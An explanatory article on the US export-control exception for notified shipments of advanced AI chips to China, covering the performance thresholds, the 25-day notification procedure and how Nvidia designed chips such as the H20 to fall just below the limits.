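# License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC): the US notification route for exporting certain AI chips to China

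## What is License Exception NAC, and which chips does it cover?

License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is a provision of US export law that lets companies ship certain AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China without a license. The exporter must notify the US government at least 25 days before the first shipment, and can use the exception only if the government does not respond by requiring a license. NAC covers chips below the top tier of US control, so the most powerful datacenter chips do not qualify.

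The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, created NAC in a rule released on October 17, 2023, which took effect a month later. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers most export controls on commercial technology. NAC is in section 740.8 of the bureau's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

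Under the EAR, whether a shipment needs a license depends mainly on the item and its destination. BIS keeps a control list, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and specifies which destinations require a license. BIS grants a license to a particular applicant, whereas a license exception is a standing permission, written into the EAR, to ship an item that would otherwise need a license if stated conditions are met.

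NAC applies to exports and reexports to Macau and to destinations in Country Group D:5, the list of places under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places, wherever the company itself operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country is treated like its parent. In October 2023 BIS also extended the license requirement to most countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. Exporters could send eligible chips to those countries without notifying BIS, under an exception that has been separate from NAC since April 2024 and is called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

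### Why BIS rewrote its chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first version of the chip controls a year earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on October 7, 2022. The rule created ECCN 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced computing chips, and required a license to send those chips to China or Macau. BIS was concerned that AI models trained on them could help design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and improve military planning and logistics. It controlled the chips by performance partly because Chinese policy deliberately joins civilian and military technology, which makes purely civilian sales hard to identify.

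The 2022 entry set thresholds for a chip's processing speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because developers train large AI models on many chips that have to keep passing results to one another. But over the following year, BIS learned from published reporting, public comments and US intelligence agencies that some chips below the thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

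So in October 2023 BIS replaced the test. It dropped interconnect bandwidth from 3A090, which means that slowing a chip's links no longer takes it out of the entry, and it added a measure called performance density. (The document is not quite consistent on this. In a reply to one commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the bandwidth parameter, but the new text of 3A090 has none. A bandwidth figure does appear in ECCN 3A991, a much less restrictive entry for lesser chips.)

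### How BIS measures a chip

Commenters had also complained about the unit in the 2022 rule, trillions of operations per second, because nobody had defined an "operation". BIS agreed that the figure was ambiguous. It considered compiling a practitioner's guide, then decided to simplify the calculation instead, and worked on the new definition with its technical advisory committee on information systems. The result is total processing performance (TPP):

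TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist largely of this step. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets, by industry convention, count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication.

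An exporter can usually calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the speed on its datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The exporter adds up the scores if a chip has several processing units, and uses the highest score if it can work at several bit lengths.

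For the speed in the formula, BIS uses the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure for dense matrices, which are grids of numbers where the chip has to process every entry. Some AI chips run faster on "sparse" matrices, in which many entries are zero, because they can skip the zeros. An exporter who used a sparse figure would overstate the TPP and might put the chip in too high a band.

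Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind found in modern chips. Memory dies and dies with older, flat transistors do not count, so adding them to the package does not lower the density. A manufacturer can lower it by spreading the same processing power over a larger modern die, but this makes the chip more expensive to produce.

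BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around a TPP limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have the same combined TPP as one chip with 4,800, but a limit on TPP alone would not cover them. Under the density test, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the top tier if its applicable die area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

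### The thresholds

ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for a less powerful band. A chip falls into a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's tests. In October 2023 these were:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
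| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

(BIS revised paragraph .a in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).)

The second test for .b has no upper limit on TPP, so on a literal reading, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 meets the tests for both .a and .b. A datacenter chip that meets both is still ineligible for the exception, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes any item that is for datacenters and meets the parameters of .a.

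### Datacenter chips and other chips

Performance settles only half of the question. The other half is whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for use in datacenters.

Datacenter chips in 3A090.a need a license for China, while those in 3A090.b may use NAC. For chips that are neither designed nor marketed for datacenters, such as gaming chips, the treatment depends only on TPP. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall in 3A090.a but may still use NAC. Those below 4,800 are outside 3A090 under Note 2, whatever their density.

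Suppose a datacenter chip does 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second on an applicable die area of 600 square millimetres. Its TPP is 300 × 8 = 2,400 and its density is 2,400 ÷ 600 = 4.0, so it falls in .b and may use NAC. If the manufacturer fits the same performance onto 400 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.0, so the chip falls in .a and needs a license. If the area were instead 1,600 square millimetres, the density would be 1.5 and the chip would be outside 3A090.

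Suppose the manufacturer designs and sells the original 600-square-millimetre chip only for gaming. Its TPP is below 4,800, so Note 2 excludes it from 3A090 and the exporter does not need NAC. A faster gaming chip that performs 700 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 5,600. That puts it in 3A090.a, but the exporter may use NAC because the chip is not a datacenter chip. A datacenter chip with the same TPP would need a license.

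BIS wrote Note 2 to keep the expanded thresholds from capturing more and more consumer chips. However, the note has a fixed ceiling, so as gaming chips get faster, those that exceed it become controlled again. A chip outside 3A090 may still need a license under another entry.

Much therefore depends on the words "designed or marketed", which are less exact than the numbers. Either is enough, so a chip designed for gaming counts as a datacenter chip if its manufacturer advertises it to datacenter operators. The test is based on what the manufacturer does, and a buyer might still install gaming chips in a datacenter. BIS seems to have known that the distinction was rough, because in the same rule it asked the public how to define non-datacenter chips more specifically and how to narrow 3A090 to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

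### Computers and other products that contain the chips

NAC also applies, on the same terms, to products that contain these chips. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain a 3A090 chip. One commenter objected that a single chip could bring a whole civilian product under control, and asked BIS to exempt computers unless the maker had built the chip in to evade the rules. BIS refused because exporters could then escape the control by putting chips into larger products.

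Some products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds are classified under other control-list entries, for instance because they have encryption functions. The 2022 rule covered these products with a catch-all phrase, which several commenters found unworkable because it in effect gave one product two classifications, and their compliance systems could not handle that. In 2023 BIS added a new paragraph, .z, to nine existing entries to cover these products. Items in the .z paragraphs are also eligible for NAC, unless they are for datacenters and meet the 3A090.a parameters.

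The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inadvertently left out the paragraph of 4A090 for computers with chips from the .b band. It added the paragraph in April 2024 in a set of corrections, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

### Why BIS created a middle tier

BIS controlled the .b band of 3A090 because these chips, although less powerful, could still train large-scale AI systems in the hands of "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". It did not require a license for every chip in 3A090, but it asked for notice of .b shipments so that it and the other agencies that review exports could assess the national security risk before a shipment left.

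In the heading of that part of the rule, BIS describes NAC as an exception for "consumer-grade" chips. This fits the fast gaming chips in .a, but not the datacenter chips in .b. The exception was a real concession for the .b chips. BIS had introduced performance density because many small chips can do the work of a few large ones, and a rich enough buyer could do the same with .b chips, at greater expense. BIS still got advance notice of the sale and could stop it by requiring a license.

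BIS also wanted a more direct way to separate dangerous uses from the rest, so it asked for proposals on chips that could not work together in large numbers, which it might then exempt from 3A090. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Buyers could train small and medium-sized models on such a product but would struggle to connect enough of these products to train a very large one. Performance thresholds cannot make that distinction because they apply to each chip separately, while the risk depends on how many chips a buyer connects.

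BIS reviewed license applications for 3A090 chips bound for China, Macau and other D:5 destinations under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. It presumed approval for most other destinations that needed a license, unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Under NAC, an exporter with an eligible chip could avoid the presumption of denial by filing a notification. BIS estimated that it would receive 3,000 NAC notifications a year, compared with 200 additional license applications from the rule's other changes.

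In April 2024 BIS softened the presumption of denial in two related provisions, one on manufacturing and other end uses and one on the activities of US persons. Under both, it adopted case-by-case review of applications for the chips and products that may use NAC, which it described as "less sensitive".

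## How does a company use the exception?

Suppose a US company wants to sell the NAC-eligible, 600-square-millimetre datacenter chip from the earlier example to a cloud provider in China. The company has to classify the chip, obtain a purchase order, check the buyer, notify BIS, wait for an answer and report the shipment to US customs. BIS introduced this procedure in October 2023 and rewrote much of it in a rule that took effect on April 4, 2024. The steps here follow the 2024 text, with the 2023 text for comparison.

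### Classifying the chip

The exporter first determines the chip's control-list entry, its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and whether the chip counts as a datacenter chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the list of eligible entries unchanged in April 2024. The exporter can do the classification itself. When BIS created NAC, it did not ask for an official classification, but it advised that having one would help because its staff would already know the chip's performance.

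Density is the harder figure to calculate, because the exporter has to decide which pieces of silicon to count. BIS answered several questions about this in its December *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). The exporter counts the whole of a logic die, including any SRAM (fast memory built into the same die). If logic dies are stacked, the exporter adds up the area of every level. Both answers lower the density, which helps the exporter. A reseller that doesn't know the density can authorize BIS to ask the manufacturer, although BIS expected that it would usually have the figure already.

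If a product is in the .z paragraph of ECCN 5A002, 5A004 or 5D002, the exporter must also meet the terms of License Exception ENC, which covers encryption products and can require a separate classification request. BIS (2024) added this requirement to the 2023 text of section 740.8 in April so that exporters could not use NAC to get around ENC's procedures.

In the same rule, BIS restored several older controls on .z items, such as those for national security and missile technology, which it had removed by mistake in 2023. BIS worried, among other things, that an exporter could make another controlled product eligible for NAC by putting an advanced chip in it.

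### The purchase order and the buyer

The exporter needs a written purchase order before it ships. Commercial samples are exempt, but a sample going to China still needs a notification. Both rules date from 2023. In April 2024, BIS extended the purchase-order requirement to transfers within a country.

Next, the exporter checks whether part 744 or part 746 of the EAR requires a license for the sale. If either does, the exporter cannot use NAC. Part 744 covers end uses and end users that concern the US government, including supercomputers in China and the companies on BIS's Entity List. Part 746 covers embargoes and sanctions, so countries such as Russia and Iran are ineligible even though they are in Country Group D:5.

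BIS made one exception to this bar, for section 744.23(a)(3). That section requires a license to send advanced chips to a company in a country otherwise outside the controls if the company's headquarters or parent is in China. BIS wrote it to stop Chinese cloud companies from training models in datacenters abroad. NAC overrides the requirement for eligible chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company's subsidiary in such a country could not receive them under NAC.

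The 2023 text also barred any sale under NAC for a military end use or to a military end user. BIS removed this second bar in April 2024, calling it "redundant" because the general bar already covers every sale that needs a license under part 744, which contains the EAR's military rules.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with what the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in October 2023, that the military bar in NAC applied to more countries than the military rules in sections 744.17 and 744.21. If the bureau was right, the exception no longer automatically excludes a military sale that falls outside parts 744 and 746.

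An exporter still cannot use NAC for a military sale that needs a license under either part. For other sales to China, the remaining safeguard is the notification, which must name the end user and expected end use, so BIS can require a license. The removal probably matters more under ACA, where exporters do not notify BIS and nobody reviews the sale in advance.

### The notification

The exporter files the notification in SNAP-R, BIS's online system for license applications. It selects "Export License Application", or "Re-Export License Application" if the chips are already abroad, and enters "NAC" in the box for special purposes.

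In 2023, section 740.8 gave only the numbers of the boxes to fill in. BIS published a fuller list in the FAQs that December:

- the exporter's name and a contact person
- a description of the item, with its model name or number
- its TPP
- its performance density
- a data sheet or other document showing how the manufacturer designs and markets the item, and in particular whether it is for datacenters
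- the purchaser, the intermediate and ultimate consignees (the parties that receive the goods along the way and at the end), and the end user
- the quantity and value
- the expected end use

In April 2024 BIS amended the regulation to require companies to submit the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and its design and marketing documents. BIS needs these to determine whether the chip is eligible.

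In its guidance, BIS also sets limits that are not in section 740.8. A notification may name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and BIS returns any that name more without acting on them. A distributor may not be a party. The notification may cover up to six items, but BIS recommends sticking to one model number. These limits appeared in the December 2023 FAQs and are also in *License exceptions*, BIS's current guidance page.

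The limits constrain some sellers. A chipmaker with 20 Chinese customers needs at least 20 notifications, and it cannot use NAC to stock a wholesaler that will look for buyers later. The clearance also applies only to the exporter that filed, so two companies that sell the same chip to the same buyer must each notify BIS, as BIS acknowledged in the FAQs.

### The 25-day review

The exporter must file the notification at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment. The review period starts when SNAP-R registers it, which may be later than the day the exporter submits it. BIS then reviews the sale with the other agencies that handle export controls.

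BIS may tell the exporter at any point in this period that it needs a license. If BIS does not, the exporter checks STELA, BIS's online system for tracking applications, on the twenty-fifth day after registration. STELA either confirms that the exporter can use NAC and provides a confirmation number, or shows that the exporter must apply for a license. The exporter needs the confirmation number for its customs filing, so it cannot treat silence from BIS as permission.

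The 2023 text also gave BIS 25 days, but required it to tell the exporter in that period whether the exporter could use NAC, provided that the information in the notification was complete. Since April 2024, BIS has had to contact the exporter only if it wants a license application. Otherwise, the exporter finds the answer in STELA.

BIS also added to the 2023 text a list of events that pause the response period: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event such as extreme weather that disrupts government services, and a system failure lasting several days. BIS committed to announcing any such pause on its website. For example, if SNAP-R registers a notification on March 1, the answer is due on March 26. A ten-day government shutdown between those dates would move the deadline to April 5.

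The list does not include questions to the exporter or disagreements among the reviewing agencies, so an agency with doubts cannot simply ask for more time under this provision. If the doubts remain on day 25, BIS presumably has to either clear the sale or require a license.

### The customs filing

With the confirmation number, the exporter can report the shipment in the Automated Export System (AES), the US government's system for electronic export declarations. The Census Bureau updated AES for the exception in March 2024, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) gives the reporting instructions.

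On the export declaration, an exporter to China enters code C67 and the confirmation number, which is the letter A and six digits. For an item in a .z paragraph, the exporter enters the ECCN without the .z and puts ".z" at the start of the product description. The exporter must file the declaration for .z shipments even if they are worth less than $2,500, the usual threshold for filing.

License code C68 originally covered NAC shipments that needed no notification, and exporters entered "NAC" in place of a confirmation number. After BIS split the exception, these shipments came under ACA. The code kept its old name until August 2024, when *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) renamed it and changed the entry to "ACA".

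### What the split changed

When BIS split ACA from NAC, it kept both in section 740.8 and put every shipment that needs no notification under ACA. These include transfers within China and the other D:5 destinations, which did not need a notification in 2023 either. So if the end user that BIS reviewed in a notification later sells the chips to another company in China, neither company has to notify BIS. The sale does need a written purchase order, and the bar on sales that need a license under part 744 or 746 still applies. If the exporter knew of the planned resale when it filed, it gave BIS the wrong end user.

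In April, BIS also clarified the notification requirement by adding Chinese companies abroad to it. The 2023 text made these companies eligible for NAC, but its notification requirement mentioned only exports to Macau or a D:5 destination. A literal reader could have concluded that a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere needed no notice, though BIS had already rejected that reading in its December 2023 FAQs.

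The written rule on repeat shipments became much tighter in 2024. Under the 2023 text, an exporter planning several shipments had to notify BIS only before the first, and the regulation did not say whether later ones had to go to the same buyer. Under the 2024 text, one notification covers further shipments only if they contain the same items, go to the same end user, and stay within the total quantity and dollar value in the notification.

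The exporter may estimate those totals from expected future sales, so they do not have to match the first purchase order. Suppose the cloud provider orders 1,000 chips at $10,000 each and the exporter expects to sell it 5,000 in all. The exporter can notify BIS of 5,000 chips worth $50 million and ship them in batches, as long as it has a purchase order for each batch. If it raises the price to $12,500 before the first shipment, it reaches the $50 million limit after 4,000 chips and has to file again.

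### The paperwork estimates

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects information from the public. BIS wanted to publish the October 2023 rule sooner than the usual process allowed, so on October 12 Eileen Albanese, the BIS director responsible for national security controls, asked OMB for emergency clearance (*Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, 2023).

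BIS estimated that its 3,000 expected notifications would take exporters 950 hours a year in total, or 19 minutes each. But it also estimated that the form exporters use takes 29.4 minutes, which would come to 1,470 hours. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the form's total burden, which BIS's *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form* put at 35,739 hours for 72,744 respondents.

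The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimate of 19 minutes per notification probably leaves out most of the work. An exporter that has to identify the end user, check it against part 744 and collect the technical documents is likely to need far longer. The BIS forecast of 3,000 filings was also uncertain. BIS had expected its October 2022 controls to produce 1,700 license applications a year, but acknowledged receiving fewer in the first year. In April 2024 it repeated its estimates of filings and hours, although it had just restricted repeat shipments in a way that could lead to more filings.

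### Whether NAC is really an exception

An exporter could fairly call NAC just a fast license application. The exporter fills in a license form, waits for several agencies to review the sale and cannot ship without a number from BIS. The April 2024 rule made NAC more like a license application, because exporters had previously marked the form "Other" and now had to mark it as an export or reexport license. In her memo to OMB, Albanese described NAC as a "prior notification and approval process".

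BIS's discretion is a stronger argument than the form, which proves little because BIS also uses it for classification requests and other filings. In its FAQs, BIS said exporters could not assume that it would clear every eligible product and use the 25 days only to check the specifications. It would require a license application for any notification that raised national security concerns, which could involve the type of item, the quantity, the end user or the end use. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips for much the same reason. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements for Updated Semiconductor, Advanced Computing Export Controls*, took this to mean that exporters should not count on routine authorization after 25 days.

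Still, a NAC filer is better off than a license applicant. The filer gets an answer after 25 days unless one of the listed events stops the count. For license applications, section 750.4 of the EAR gives the agencies 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, and it allows more kinds of delay.

The more important difference is the starting point of the review. A license applicant who wants to send these chips to China has to overcome a presumption of denial. Under NAC, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2023, the exporter receives confirmation if nobody objects. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in April 2024 narrowed this difference only somewhat, because the main presumption of denial for China stayed in place.

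An ordinary license can also cover several shipments, up to a stated quantity and value, so the rule on repeat shipments is less of an advantage than it seems.

The objection is largely right about the procedure, but it understates how much the default favors the exporter. That default is only valuable if BIS seldom objects, and section 740.8 sets no standard for when BIS may require a license. An exporter that doesn't get confirmation has to apply for a license, and for a sale to China it then faces the presumption of denial it was supposed to avoid by using NAC.

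## How did Nvidia and other chipmakers respond?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported in early 2024 and again in its next annual report that NAC had produced no approvals for customers in China. By then it was building chips that fell just below the NAC band and needed neither a license nor a notice. The most important, the H20, earned Nvidia billions of dollars until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to export it.

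### Nvidia's first disclosures

On October 17, 2023, the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new license requirements covered its A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 chips. It did not mention NAC, although the L40 and the RTX 4090 appear to have been eligible. It expected no meaningful near-term effect on its financial results because demand elsewhere was strong.

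Nvidia had designed the 800 series for China after the 2022 controls, and the new rule closed off that market. Fortune (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November.

The government cut that window short on October 23, when it told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to datacenter products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. These included the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

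### What Nvidia reported about NAC

In its annual report for fiscal 2024, filed on February 21, 2024, Nvidia complained that the government was evaluating license requests in a closed process without clear standards. Nvidia gave the NAC process as an example, writing that it "has not resulted in approvals for exports of products to customers in China". Nvidia repeated the sentence in its report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025.

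Nvidia did not disclose how many notices it had filed, for which chips, or how BIS had answered them. It probably filed at least some, because the complaint would make little sense otherwise. If it filed in 2023, BIS almost certainly objected, because the 25-day review would otherwise have ended in a confirmation. Nvidia may instead have filed later, or withdrawn its notices after talking to officials.

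The sentence presumably describes only Nvidia's own experience, since the company would not normally see its competitors' notices. The sentence also doesn't cover sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Nvidia's fiscal 2026 report no longer mentions NAC in its discussion of export controls. This might mean BIS had started approving notices, but it is at least as likely that Nvidia had stopped trying to get them approved, or that NAC no longer mattered compared with the company's larger problems in China.

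In February 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the US government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted chips to China (Fortune, 2024). China's share of Nvidia's datacenter revenue, once as high as a quarter, had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the quarter that ended in January 2024.

Nvidia reported that China's share of datacenter revenue fell from 19% in fiscal 2023 to 14% in fiscal 2024. Sales to China still rose, from about $2.8 billion to about $6.7 billion, because total datacenter revenue more than tripled, to $47.5 billion. The October 2023 rule affected only the last few months of fiscal 2024, which is when the sharp drop came.

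### Which Nvidia chips qualified?

The table applies the October 2023 thresholds to seven Nvidia chips. Speeds are in trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second and areas are in square millimetres. The results are approximate calculations, not official BIS classifications.

| Chip | Speed | Die area | TPP | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 | 609 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC possible |
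| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 588.4 | 609 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| L40 (datacenter) | 362 | 609 | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b, NAC possible |
| L4 (datacenter) | 242 | 295 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, license |
| H20 (datacenter) | 296 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| L20 (datacenter) | 239 | 609 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Outside 3A090 |
| L2 (datacenter) | 193 | 295 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Outside 3A090 |

Nvidia's disclosures fit these results. The government's October 23 list left out the RTX 4090, a gaming chip that exceeds 4,800, and the L40, a datacenter chip that is below 4,800. In its fiscal 2025 report, Nvidia named the L4 and L40S, but not the L40, among the products that met the criteria for 3A090.a.

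The L4 has about a third of the RTX 4090's processing power, but it needs a license because it fits that power into half the area. BIS designed the density test to cover small chips like this.

The H20 is the most interesting case. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. (It does half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same score.) Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91. It then has to avoid all four tests in 3A090:

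- The first test for .a requires a TPP of 4,800, about twice the H20's.
- The second test for .a requires a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 has, and a density of 5.92, which it does not.
- The first test for .b requires a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The H20 has the density but is 32 points short on TPP.
- The second test for .b requires a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. The H20 has the TPP, but its density is 9% too low.

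If the H20 performed 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296, it would have a TPP of 2,400 and Nvidia would have to notify BIS before selling it to China.

### Did Nvidia aim below the NAC band?

Nvidia almost certainly designed four of its chips to fall just below the limits. The H20 is 1.3% below the TPP limit that would bring it into the .b band. The L20 is about 2% below the density limit, the L2 is 3.5% below the 1,600 TPP limit, and the RTX 4090 D is about 2% below the limit for gaming chips. It is hard to believe that all four landed this close to different limits by accident.

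In its fiscal 2024 report, Nvidia wrote that it was working on new datacenter products, including some that required neither a license nor "advance notice before each shipment". Advance notice is what distinguishes NAC, so Nvidia was evidently trying to avoid needing the exception as well as a license. It had already begun to ship alternatives to China in small volumes. A year later, Nvidia reported that it had expanded its range to include such products, and in May 2025 it described the H20 as "designed primarily for the China market" (Nvidia, 2025).

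Press reports named the H20, L20 and L2 in early November 2023, before the exception took effect, so Nvidia must have chosen their specifications without knowing how BIS would treat a NAC notice. It is therefore unlikely that Nvidia turned to these chips only because BIS was blocking its notices, though the lack of approvals gave it a good reason to continue with them.

There were also ordinary commercial reasons. A chip outside 3A090 isn't subject to NAC's limits on end users and distributors. Nvidia could also reuse existing silicon. The H20 has the same large die as the H100 with much of its processing power disabled, which is also why its performance density is so low. Reuse explains how Nvidia could produce the chips quickly, but not why their scores are so close to the limits.

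### The argument over the thresholds

Critics of the rule argue that any fixed, published threshold gives companies a reason to build the best chip that stays below it. BIS had seen this happen with the A800 and H800. The .b band BIS added in 2023 also had a lower limit, and Nvidia soon had products below it.

A more technical criticism is that BIS measured the wrong things. TPP and performance density describe how fast a chip calculates but not its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from its memory. Calculation speed matters most for training a model, but memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model runs, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each piece of text it generates.

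The H20, which the government allowed, calculates at about 15% of the speed of the banned H100, but it reads from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. This makes the H20 slightly faster at generating text for a single user, which requires reading the whole model from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21. This limits the H20 to about 57 tokens per second and the H100 to about 48.

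This is the H20's best case. When an operator serves many users at once, each reading of the parameters can be used for all of them, so calculation speed matters more and the H100 is faster. The H100 is also faster at processing long prompts, and much faster at training.

BIS's choice was reasonable given that its main aim in 2023 was to slow the training of large models. But running trained models, which the industry calls inference, was already a big business. Nvidia estimated that about 40% of its datacenter revenue in fiscal 2024 came from inference.

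Chipmakers reply that a company selling a chip below the limit is obeying the law. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia rejects as "incorrect" the allegations that it follows the letter of the rules but not their spirit, and that legitimate business exploits "loopholes". Nvidia also argues that shifting controls push customers toward foreign competitors and make new products risky to develop, since the government may restrict a chip by the time it is ready.

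On the first point, Nvidia is largely right. BIS published exact thresholds, chose not to control chips that fell below them, and could hardly have been surprised by the result. But the government did not treat the thresholds as a commitment. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the next day. The Commerce Department did not control the H20 until April 2025, under a new administration.

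### How the government restricted the H20

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed the following week. The requirement also applied to other D:5 destinations and to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in any of these places. It covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Nvidia therefore could not avoid the requirement by slightly reducing the H20's processing speed. The government had also brought back interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, which BIS had dropped from 3A090 in 2023, and added memory bandwidth, which critics said was missing.

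The government could do this without amending 3A090. Under part 744, BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a license for a specified item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for or diverted to a prohibited purpose. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. For the H20, the stated concern was that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

Such a letter also rules out NAC, because its license requirement comes from part 744. A letter can therefore impose a license requirement on an eligible chip just as it can on one below the band.

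BIS can issue these letters quickly because it does not have to publish them or seek comments on them. The letters bind only the companies that receive them, and a competitor may not know that a similar chip is at risk until it gets its own letter. The government had already sent Nvidia company-specific notices in July 2023, for some A100 and H100 sales to the Middle East and elsewhere, and again that October.

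### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia reported in May 2025 that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in its latest quarter, before the requirement took effect. These sales were about a tenth of its total revenue, so its strategy of staying below the thresholds had succeeded commercially. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the next.

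Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. It had designed the chip mainly for China, so it had few other places to sell it. The company had first estimated the charge at up to $5.5 billion, the figure reported in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Faces $5.5Bn Charge as US Export Restrictions Hit H20 AI Chips*. The charge lowered Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter from about 71% to 61%.

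A NAC notice would have exposed Nvidia to less of this risk, because the company could have waited for BIS's answer before building up so much stock. But given its record with NAC, it might have sold nothing. Even after the charge, more than a year of H20 sales was probably better for Nvidia than a series of rejected notices.

### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel also adapted to the controls by developing accelerators for China, though on a smaller scale than Nvidia. AMD developed the MI308, a version of its MI300. In April 2025 it disclosed that it now needed a license to export the chip, and warned of charges of up to about $800 million. Intel had prepared slower versions of its Gaudi 3 for Chinese customers in 2024. These products are not evidence that either company filed a NAC notice, and Nvidia's account of the process is not evidence of their experience with it.

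### What happened after the government granted licenses

In August 2025 the US government granted licenses for some H20 sales to certain customers in China. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but did not publish a regulation requiring it. Nvidia said it earned about $60 million under those licenses in fiscal 2026, little more than 1% of what it had made from the H20 in a single quarter before the restriction. AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

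US controls were no longer the only obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. Nvidia reported that the Chinese government was discouraging customers from buying its datacenter products, including those designed to comply with US rules, and encouraging them to buy from Chinese competitors. After US legislators proposed mandatory features for exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did.

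On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust regulators also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export controls. In their preliminary view, this also broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia therefore faced legal risk in China, as well as in the United States, when it designed weaker chips for the Chinese market.

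By early 2026, Nvidia considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's datacenter computing market, and its February outlook assumed no revenue from that market (Nvidia, 2026). By the end of April 2026, it had not yet earned anything from new licenses for the more powerful H200. It could still ship gaming and workstation chips to China without NAC because they were outside the controls.

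## How have later rules changed the exception, and what applies now?

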